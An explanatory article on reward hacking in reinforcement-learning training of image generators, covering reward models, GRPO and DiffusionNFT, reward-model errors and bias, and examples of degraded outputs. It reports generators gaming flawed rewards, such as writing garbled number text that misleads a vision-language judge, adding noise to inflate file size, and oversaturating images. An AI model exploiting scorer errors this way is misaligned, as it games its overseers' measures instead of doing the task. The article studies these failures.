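# Reward hacking and reward-model errors in image generation

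## How an image generator is trained on learned rewards

Reward hacking in image generation is a training failure in which a generator's scores keep rising because its images exploit mistakes in the scoring, while the images get no better or get worse. It can happen because developers now train image generators in two phases. In pretraining, the generator learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures. Developers then have it produce new images, score them automatically, and adjust it to make high-scoring images more likely. This second phase is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes it as a standard way to improve current generators, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers since mid-2025 on one family of methods for it.

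The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number in place of a human judgment. A training run uses too many images for people to score them all. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) score 1,152 images for each of 150 updates to the generator, or about 173,000 images in total.

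### How generators make images

During pretraining, a diffusion model learns to estimate real images from copies mixed with random noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe it as dominant in image generation. Write x_0 for a real image and x_1 for a sample of pure noise. A blend of the two at "time" t, between 0 and 1, is

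x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

The network takes the blend, the time and the prompt as input and learns to predict the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator in many of these experiments, takes 40 steps by default. These steps involve no randomness, so the prompt and the starting noise (the "seed") together determine the picture.

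Autoregressive generators work more like language models. They treat an image as a long sequence of tokens, each representing part of the image, and predict the probability of each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole image. Many RL methods need that number, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffusionNFT* that diffusion models can only approximate it, with some drawbacks. Much of the method design described below is meant to get around this. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) applies the same family of RL methods to autoregressive generators, but most of the work on reward hacking in images concerns diffusion and flow models.

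### From human choices to a number

Most reward models learn from comparisons. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected more than half a million examples through a web application. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. When two images are close in quality, people can usually say which is better more reliably than they can give each one a mark out of ten.

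The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. The reward model gives image A the score r_A and image B the score r_B, and the formula converts the gap into a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives image A a score of r_A = 2.0 and image B a score of r_B = 1.0. The gap is 1.0, exp(−1.0) is 0.368, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.368, or about 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, this loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). When 73 out of 100 people choose A, the updates cancel out and the gap stays the same.

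The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would fit the data as well as any other pair one point apart, and a score on its own has no natural zero. The gap measures how often people agree on which image is better, not how much better it is. If 95 people in 100 slightly prefer A, the fitted gap is about 2.9, while a serious defect that only half of them notice can produce a much smaller gap. The formula also doesn't include people's reasons for choosing, so the network can use whatever visible feature best predicts their choices.

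Published reward models vary this method somewhat. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, then split the rankings into 136,892 pairs. Kirstain and colleagues used a form algebraically equivalent to the one above, with a target of one half for ties. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced each single score with a bell curve that has a mean and a width, so that inconsistent annotations do less damage.

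In 2023, PickScore, the reward model from Pick-a-Pic, matched users' choices with an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Beating the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because they did not know what the users had in mind when they wrote their prompts. The scores suggest that a good part of what people choose is hard to predict from the prompt and the images alone.

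### The families of reward

The 2023 scorers are built on CLIP or BLIP, networks trained on images and captions to represent both in a comparable form. PickScore and the early versions of HPS (Human Preference Score) use CLIP, and ImageReward uses BLIP. PickScore converts the prompt and the image into a list of numbers each, then multiplies the two lists together to get the score. Later preference scorers replace these encoders with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and normally answers in text. A small added output layer makes the VLM produce a number instead. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 this way on 1.17 million comparisons. The newest scorer of this kind covered here, from Ban, Hsu and colleagues, uses a 27-billion-parameter VLM and about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare images from competing generators. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes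 single-number scorers as fast and convenient, but warns that they compress varied human preferences too far.

A second family of rewards measures specific properties of an image. GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions, uses an object detector to check what an image contains. Liu and colleagues turned it into a reward. For counting, the score is 1 minus the size of the error as a fraction of the number requested, so an image with three cups scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. For lettering, they read the text in the image and count the edits needed to correct it. The detector's errors carry over into the reward. Zhang and Liu found that the untrained generator draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy. The detector classifies the toy as "teddy bear", which is a separate class from "bear", so the image fails.

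The third family is VLM judges. In an early version, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) had a VLM describe each image and rewarded the generator when the description resembled the prompt. Current judges score images more directly. *PosterReward* (2026) distinguishes judges that write their score as text from those whose score comes from the probabilities they assign to a fixed set of rating categories. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that a growing number of judges write an analysis before scoring.

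A VLM can also score an image against a checklist. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a language model to break each prompt into yes/no questions once, in advance. During training, a VLM answers the questions for every image, and the reward is the share of yes answers. If the answer to "is there a cat?" is no, then "is the cat black?" also counts as no. On 1,810 questions answered by a human annotator, the best VLM's answers matched the annotator's 93.0% of the time, and those of the cheaper VLM used for training matched 91.9% of the time.

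All of these can be pointwise, scoring each image on its own. A pairwise reward model instead takes two images and predicts which is better. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to compare every image in a group with every other, and each image's win rate becomes its reward. An image that is preferred in six of its eight comparisons gets a reward of 0.75.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

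Black and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to image generation by treating each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy, which is the part being trained, is the generator, and it assigns probabilities to the possible next images. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the reward model's score for the finished image.

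The probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular image is intractable to compute, but each denoising step follows a normal distribution around the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training can use the probabilities of the steps instead.

Flow models need one more adjustment because their steps are not random. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at each step and correct the velocity so that the images at every noise level follow the same distribution as before. The network determines the centre of each step's bell curve, and a preset schedule determines its width. Training can therefore shift a step's most likely result but cannot widen the range of results, a limit that Zhang and Liu stress. To save time, Liu and colleagues use 10 steps to generate training images and 40 in actual use.

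### Group relative policy optimisation

The most common way to use the final score is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt (24 in the released Flow-GRPO models), and the reward model scores each. The advantage of image i is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

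If four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the first image more likely and the steps that led to the last one less likely. Every step of an image's trajectory gets the same advantage, because only the finished image receives a reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the differences between rewards when a group's rewards are close together.

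The update works through a probability ratio. For each step, ρ is the probability of that step under the generator's current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the image. GRPO maximises the average, over images and steps, of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a step with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and lowering the probability of a step with a negative advantage brings none once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. This keeps one batch of images from changing the generator too much.

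The last term penalizes the generator for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reward training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. For a flow model, the divergence at each step is the squared difference between the two networks' predicted velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the time and the noise level. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Clipping compares the generator only with a recent version of itself, so small changes can still add up over many updates. The KL term limits this slower drift because it always compares the generator with the original.

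### DiffusionNFT

Zheng and colleagues avoid step probabilities altogether. Their method, DiffusionNFT, also samples several images per prompt, but it then converts each raw reward into a weight r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½·clip((raw reward − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

Here Z is a scaling constant. An average image gets r = 0.5, and a very good one gets 1. Next the method mixes fresh noise into the finished image, just as in pretraining, and the network predicts the velocity v. The loss is

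r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ. In these formulas v_θ is the prediction of the network under training, v_old is the prediction of the version that made the images, and β is a mixing coefficient, unrelated to the β in GRPO.

The case β = 1, which Ban, Hsu and colleagues use, shows what the formula does. Then v⁺ is simply the new prediction, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. For a single image taken alone, the loss is smallest when

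v_θ − v_old = (2r − 1)·(v − v_old)

With r = 1, the network takes a full step towards reproducing the image. With r = 0.5 it doesn't change, and with r = 0 it takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction. The reward sets the direction and size of what is otherwise an ordinary pretraining step.

The method needs only finished images and their scores, so developers can generate the images with any sampler. Zheng and colleagues report that it is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. In their tests, it reached a GenEval score of 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

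### Backpropagation through the reward model

GRPO and DiffusionNFT use only the score an image receives. But a neural reward model is differentiable, so one can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Xu and colleagues used this in their ReFL algorithm. ReFL denoises without tracking gradients until a randomly chosen step between the 30th and 40th of 40, then predicts the finished image directly. The reward model scores that prediction, and ReFL backpropagates the gradient of the score through the image to update the generator's weights.

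They chose late steps because the reward scores were uniformly low for predictions from the first 15 steps and reliably separated good images from bad ones only after about the 30th. They also mixed in the ordinary pretraining loss to slow overfitting.

The reward model's gradient provides far more information than a single number per image, but it also gives the generator the most direct way to exploit any weakness in the reward model. The approach is hard to extend to rewards that change in jumps, such as a count of detected cups or a written "yes", because they have no useful gradient.

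### Why a rising curve is not enough

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for human judgement, the true reward. Because nobody can collect human judgements for every image, experiments often substitute a second scorer, called a gold scorer, that was not used in training. Over-optimisation means training past the point where raising the proxy reward starts to lower the true reward. Reward hacking, which can cause this, means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors rather than by making better images. Usage varies, and Liu and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where the reward rises while image quality or diversity declines.

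An image's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error, and training receives only the sum. Suppose two images for different prompts both score 0.2 above their group's mean, one because it puts a cup to the left of an umbrella, as its prompt specifies, and the other because the reward model scores strong colours too highly. If the other scores in the two groups match, both images receive the same advantage in GRPO and the same weight in DiffusionNFT, and learning from either raises the average reward on the training plot by the same amount.

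Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward twice, once with the KL term and once without, and then measured general image quality on a separate set of prompts.

| Generator | GenEval (the proxy reward) | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward (human preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| After RL, with KL term | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| After RL, without KL term | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |

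Judged by the proxy reward, the two runs are equally successful. Only the other columns separate them.

A second scorer can also miss problems. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL term, the images collapsed into a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Their quality measures did not fall, probably because, they suggest, those measures overlap with PickScore. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

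A fall on the second measure can have more than one explanation. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv3 alone. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while faithfulness to the prompt, measured by their checklist, fell by roughly 14%. This may be reward hacking, or the people whose votes trained HPSv3 may have cared more about beauty than about missing details. In that case, the reward model reproduced their preferences correctly, but those preferences were the wrong target.

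Judgments of overall image quality can depend on which VLM is the judge. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, once with their Arena reward model and once with PickScore, and used two VLMs to compare the results with the untrained generator's images. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the Arena-trained images were preferred 51% of the time and the PickScore-trained images 46%. With GPT-5.4, the order reversed, at 42% and 52%.

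## What visual reward models get wrong on fixed images

Researchers can look for a reward model's errors before anyone trains a generator on its scores. They collect a fixed set of images, ask people to compare or rate them, and check how often the reward model gives the same answer. These tests show which mistakes the model makes and how common they are on ordinary images, but they don't directly show what happens once training starts to favour images the reward model gets wrong.

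### Agreement with human choices

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) contains human judgements on 1,000 pairs of images for text-to-image generation and 1,000 for image editing. The images come from generators such as GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three annotators compared each pair without knowing which generator had made which image. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the image most annotators preferred, so random guessing scores about 50%. Each VLM judge compares every pair in both orders, because these models tend to favour whichever image comes first.

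| Reward model | Type | Accuracy on text-to-image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | match between image and text | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | preference scorer | 54.0% |
| PickScore | preference scorer | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | preference scorer | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLM judge | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLM judge | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VLM judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | VLM judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM judge | 74.4% |

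According to Hu and colleagues, HPSv3 builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the ten-point difference between the two roughly shows what preference training adds. Larger VLMs do better than HPSv3 without this training. Hu and colleagues suspect that many preference scorers misjudge images from newer generators because they learned from images made by older ones. This explanation fits results on the older datasets behind PickScore and HPS, where Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, found prompted VLM judges up to 10% worse than trained reward models.

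Figures from 2026 are only a little higher. Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I*, a leaderboard of published results, lists 75.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone and 78.9% when the model uses criteria generated for the prompt. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.0% with a model of only 9 billion parameters, trained to write a list of weighted criteria before scoring. The same model got 74.1% on GenAI-Bench, another set of human comparisons, and 84.5% on a variant called GenAI-Bench-Verified, so the choice of pairs and labels can evidently change one model's accuracy by ten points.

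People agreed with each other on 95.3% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 96.3% of the editing pairs, but two rounds of filtering widen the gap between people and models. Hu and colleagues first had nine VLMs judge the candidate pairs and removed those on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed, which made the test harder for VLMs. After the annotators voted, the researchers also removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, which raised the human figures. Only about half of the pairs that people had judged remained. In Pick-a-Pic, which did no such filtering, human experts matched the users' choices 68% of the time.

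### Visual appeal and the prompt

A preference scorer learns from one choice per pair of images, and that choice reflects both how well an image follows the prompt and how good it looks. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, trained a scorer, HP, that receives only the image. It matched users' choices on 65.0% of pairs from Pick-a-Pic, compared with 64.3% for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and 74.8% for PickScore. Some of HP's success is legitimate, since a deformed hand makes an image worse under any prompt. Still, a reward model can evidently predict human preferences fairly well without measuring whether an image contains what the user requested.

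Annotation rules can add to the problem. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that the rankings behind HPS v2 put image quality ahead of fidelity to the prompt. Kao and colleagues say that standard reward models often overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. This is an observation from practice, not a measured rate.

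Judging fidelity is also harder when a prompt calls for background knowledge. The 2026 supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* reports accuracy by prompt source. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with annotators on 77.4% of pairs from RealUnify but only 61.7% from WISE, whose prompts often depend on facts about the world. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 80.1% and 71.2%. Each source supplied only about 100 pairs, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but most of the VLMs tested did worse on WISE.

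### Missed objects and unnoticed changes

A judge that gives the prompt full weight can still misread the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust Your Critic* that VLM judges hallucinate, overlook objects and misjudge spatial relations. In image editing, they noticed that VLMs asked to judge an edit often missed fine details that the models could identify when asked only to describe how the original and edited images differed.

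Zhao and colleagues score edits from 1 to 5 on two criteria. Execution measures whether the requested change was made, and consistency measures whether everything else stayed the same. Suppose the instruction is to turn a red car blue, and the edited image has a blue car but has lost a street sign. The edit should score high on execution and lower on consistency, but a judge that checks only the car will give it full marks on both.

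Their "difference-first" method therefore splits the work:

1. A VLM receives the original and the edited image, but not the instruction. It describes the obvious differences and then the detailed ones, such as changes in number, shape, texture and position.
2. The two descriptions become a single difference report.
3. A VLM acting as evaluator receives the report, both images and the instruction, and scores execution and consistency.

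In the car example, the report would list the missing sign before anyone mentioned the car. The evaluator would then only have to decide whether the instruction called for removing the sign.

The "plan-then-score" method for text-to-image generation splits evaluation between two models. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt and writes a checklist of its subjects, attributes, style and any forbidden elements. A large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then checks the image against each item and gives a final score from 1 to 5. This division makes sense because, in the yes/no checklist results described earlier, VLMs matched a human annotator on more than 90% of narrow questions.

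Zhao and colleagues used both methods to label training data, about 370,000 samples for editing and 293,000 for generation. Because bad edits are rare in public datasets, they rewrote some instructions to no longer match the edited image. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the labeled samples. The resulting scorers, FIRM-Edit-8B and FIRM-Gen-8B, don't need a difference report or a ready-made checklist.

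FIRM-Bench tests reward models against human experts' scores on 807 samples, of which 301 are scored for execution, 256 for consistency and 250 for how well a generated image follows its prompt. The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the human score, so lower is better.

| Scorer | Execution (editing) | Consistency (editing) | Following the prompt (generation) |
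|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B or FIRM-Gen-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The first row, calculated from the published counts of human scores, gives the result for a scorer that ignores the images and answers 4 every time. On consistency, GPT-4o and all three Qwen models did worse than this scorer, FIRM-Edit-8B barely beat it, and only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better. This fits the claim that VLMs struggle to notice unrequested changes, but it also exposes a weakness in the benchmark, which contains few of the badly damaged images that a reward model most needs to recognise. Zhao and colleagues aimed for an even spread of human scores, yet only 18 of the 256 consistency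 samples have a score of 1 or 2.

On generation, FIRM-Gen-8B had a lower error than Qwen3-VL-235B, the much larger model that scored its training images. The checklist probably made those scores better than the ones Qwen3-VL-235B gives unaided. On the harder prompts, however, FIRM-Gen-8B had a higher error than Qwen3-VL-235B (0.57 compared with 0.52).

### Scores too coarse for similar images

If a judge scores 24 images for one prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, at least five of them must get the same score, and the reward can't rank those five. Images for the same prompt often resemble each other, so many more than five may get a 4. Zhao and colleagues found that VLMs often give coarse scores like these when asked for one overall mark. *MJ-Bench*, an earlier benchmark from the time of GPT-4o, found that VLM judges were generally more accurate and stable when they gave feedback in words than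 on a numerical scale.

Developers can get finer scores in several ways. Kao and colleagues ask a VLM a set of yes/no questions and use the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself, so two images that would both pass a question might score 0.97 and 0.81. The final reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Kan and colleagues score each image from 0 to 4 on each criterion written for its prompt, with an average of about four criteria per prompt in their training data, and weight those scores too. Either method breaks most ties, but not necessarily in favor of the better image.

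Multimodal RewardBench 2 gives some evidence that reward models judge images less accurately when both come from the same generator. In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both outputs come from the same model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the generators differed and 70.4% when they were the same. For Qwen3-VL-32B, which developers can run themselves, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Hu and colleagues explain that images from different generators often differ a lot in quality, while two from the same generator call for finer judgement. GRPO and DiffusionNFT only compare images from one generator, so the lower figures are more relevant to training.

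### Richly detailed images

Ba and colleagues argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP also underrate some of the best images. Their argument concerns how CLIP compares an image v with a text t. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two, which they approximate as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Here I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) is the amount in the image, and I(v; t) is the part they share. Suppose the text contains 4 units. A plain image with 4 units, 3 of them shared, scores 3/√16 = 0.75. A richer image shares 3.6 units with the text but contains 9, because it also has texture, atmosphere and a detailed background. Its score is 3.6/√36 = 0.60. The extra detail lowers the score even though the richer image is more faithful to the prompt. The formula is an approximation meant to explain the pattern, and CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities.

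To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, and generated images from both with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 for the short prompts to 0.326 for the detailed ones, and ImageReward fell from 0.955 to 0.914. The score from an aesthetic model that ignores the prompt rose from 6.56 to 6.78. But the most accurate preference scorers hardly changed, with PickScore going from 22.03 to 22.01 and HPS v2 from 0.277 to 0.276.

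The researchers also built test triplets from Pick-a-Pic by adding an image generated from a detailed prompt to each pair that a user had compared. CLIP scored the added image above the user's favourite only 52.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for PickScore. The flaw therefore looks serious in CLIP and much milder in scorers trained on enough preferences. Even the 75.4% is hard to interpret, because Ba and colleagues assumed that the added image was the best of the three without asking people to vote on it, and users may not want a detailed background they never requested.

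Their remedy is the ICT (image-contained-text) score, which asks how much of the prompt the image contains and ignores whatever else is there. For the original Pick-a-Pic images, the training label starts from

C = min(CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. Once an image passes it, the label stays at 1. Images from detailed prompts get a label of 1 automatically. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these labels and added the image-only HP scorer to judge quality beyond that point. The ICT model then put the added image first in 100% of the test triplets, but this mainly shows that it learned the rule behind its labels. On the pairs that users had actually judged, it reached 64.7%, about the same as plain CLIP and ten points below PickScore.

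### Demographic and cultural bias

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether five widely used reward models score images differently depending on the race or gender of the person shown. They used three collections of matched images in which the person's perceived race or gender changes and the rest stays roughly the same. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work and in other settings. They paired each image with prompts about occupations, prompts about traits such as warmth and competence, or other flattering and unflattering descriptions.

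For each reward model, dataset and prompt, they fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a gender coefficient of 0.5 would mean that switching the gender shifts the score by half a standard deviation. If a reward model measured only image quality and fidelity to the prompt, its coefficients should be close to zero.

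Reward models scored men and women differently, above all for occupations. On CausalFace, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. In line with US employment statistics, reward models tended to give men higher scores for jobs that mostly men do, and women higher scores for jobs that mostly women do. However, men still scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with a female majority, while women did not score higher in occupations with a male majority. The effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because uniforms and workplaces provide other cues about the occupation.

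The researchers also ranked racial groups by score within each matched set. On average, HPS and ImageReward scored images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. This held even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so these scorers don't simply link White people with good qualities. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches its text, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

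Some of the matched images differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and prompts about personality traits are unusual for scorers trained on image requests. Neither problem easily explains why the gender gaps track employment data. But the audit doesn't establish where the bias comes from. Annotators may have preferred some groups, or the training images may have shown few female engineers.

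Reward models can also fail to match human ratings across cultures. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares four reward models with human ratings from SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian image collection. In 500 random pairs, the best of the four gave the higher score to the image people had rated higher only 46.6% of the time. That is below chance, but equal scores count as failures, and some pairs may have been nearly tied in the human ratings. The result suggests that the models' scores carried little usable information about the human ratings.

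### Random and systematic error

The errors above differ in how much harm they can do in training. The error in a reward model's score has two parts:

score = true reward + b + ε

The systematic error b depends on visible features of the image, such as strong colours or the presence of a person. The random error ε is unrelated to any feature a generator could learn to produce. Over thousands of images, positive and negative values of ε largely cancel out, so ε makes training slower and noisier without pushing it in any particular direction. The systematic error does not cancel out, because every image with a given feature gets the same bonus.

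Averages over many images can reveal systematic error. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash's text-to-image results averaged 0.80 from human raters and 0.82 from a VLM. For Janus Pro, a weaker generator, the averages were 0.61 and 0.54. The gap between the two generators was 0.28 in the VLM's scores and 0.19 in the human scores. Random errors on single images would be unlikely to produce such a difference.

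Hu and colleagues also drew nine independent judgements per pair from each VLM and took a majority vote. If most mistakes came from chance variation between answers, voting should have removed many of them, but accuracy rose by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Most of the mistakes are therefore repeatable. To mislead training, a mistake must also follow a pattern across images, and a repeatable one might not, because a VLM could misjudge one image every time for reasons that apply to no other image.

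Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reward model's errors are random or systematic. Suppose two reward models both agree with people on 75% of test pairs. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other always picks the more colourful image, which happens to be the one people prefer in 75% of the pairs. Training on the first would still favour better images on average, but training on the second would make colours ever stronger, and more colourful images would soon stop being better.

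In one Multimodal RewardBench 2 task, VLMs solve visual problems and may include images in their answers. GPT-5 judged these answers with 70.2% accuracy overall. In pairs where only one answer had images, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with images, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. A model trained on GPT-5's judgements could raise its reward by adding images, whether or not they helped.

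Rare errors matter too. If a reward model gives a very high score to one strange kind of image that makes up 0.1% of a test set, the error lowers its accuracy by at most a fraction of a point. But if the generator produces such an image even occasionally during training, the update makes similar images more likely in the next batch. Pairwise accuracy also measures only whether the order is right, so it counts tiny and enormous mistakes equally, even though an enormous one can have much more influence on training.

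Benchmark accuracy is still useful. Hu and colleagues used seven VLM judges to pick the best of eight outputs from a generator, and the judges with higher benchmark accuracy picked better images, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. When GPT-5 picked from the outputs of the generator FLUX, the score on a separate test rose from 73% to 79%. But picking from eight images is mild selection, and it leaves the generator unchanged. Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on scores from Qwen3-VL-8B and, separately, from Qwen3-VL-32B. The larger judge had the lower error on FIRM-Bench (0.54 against 0.63), but the generator trained on its scores did worse on three of five measures.

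## What images look like after training against a flawed reward

Training against a flawed reward usually changes images in a recognisable way that depends on the reward. Black and colleagues published some of the earliest examples in 2023, when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards in turn.

Black and colleagues used file size as one of these rewards. They kept every image at 512 by 512 pixels, compressed it as a JPEG and gave a higher reward for a larger file. Sharp edges and fine irregular texture compress poorly as JPEGs, so the generator added both to its pictures of animals. With further training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The reward measured file size correctly throughout, but file size has little to do with whether a picture is worth looking at. When the researchers rewarded small files instead, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed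 whatever was left.

In the other well-known case, the reward model did misread the images. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward depended on how LLaVA, an early VLM, described the picture. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Even half-legible lettering was enough to mislead LLaVA about the count. Researchers call misleading a model with text in this way a typographic attack.

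Other rewards changed the style and left the subject intact. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, and most of the highest-rated images were artworks. Training on it turned naturalistic animal pictures into artistic drawings. Training on LLaVA's descriptions, with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", produced images that followed the prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Pictures of animals doing human things may mostly be illustrations in the pretraining data, or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second would be an error in the reward, and the images look the same under both explanations.

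### Four rewards on one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small autoregressive generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS v2, the CLIP-based preference scorer
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt
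- ORM (outcome reward model), a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together

Eight existing scorers rated the images throughout training. Each run raised the score it was trained on and the scores most closely related to it, while the others improved little or fell. Training on Grounding DINO, for instance, also raised the ORM score, since both depend on recognisable objects. It did not raise HPS, the LAION aesthetic score or DeQA, a measure of image quality.

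The HPS run produced vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds. Eventually its images became so saturated that they looked unreal, and objects appeared less reliably in the requested positions. Grounding DINO and ORM pushed the generator towards simple scenes with the named objects in the middle. These images matched their prompts better but were flatter and less varied. A large object against a plain background is probably easy to detect, and neither reward increases for an interesting setting. The combined reward did not balance the two tendencies, and its images stayed saturated because training continued to favour gains in HPS.

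The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* repeats the experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B and reports results on WISE. One WISE prompt describes a famous red bridge over a bay in San Francisco without naming it. GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
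|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, also rated the images as more attractive after the HPS run, so HPS was not simply scoring ugly images as beautiful. It rewarded a kind of beauty that came with a clear loss of realism, which the score did not reflect.

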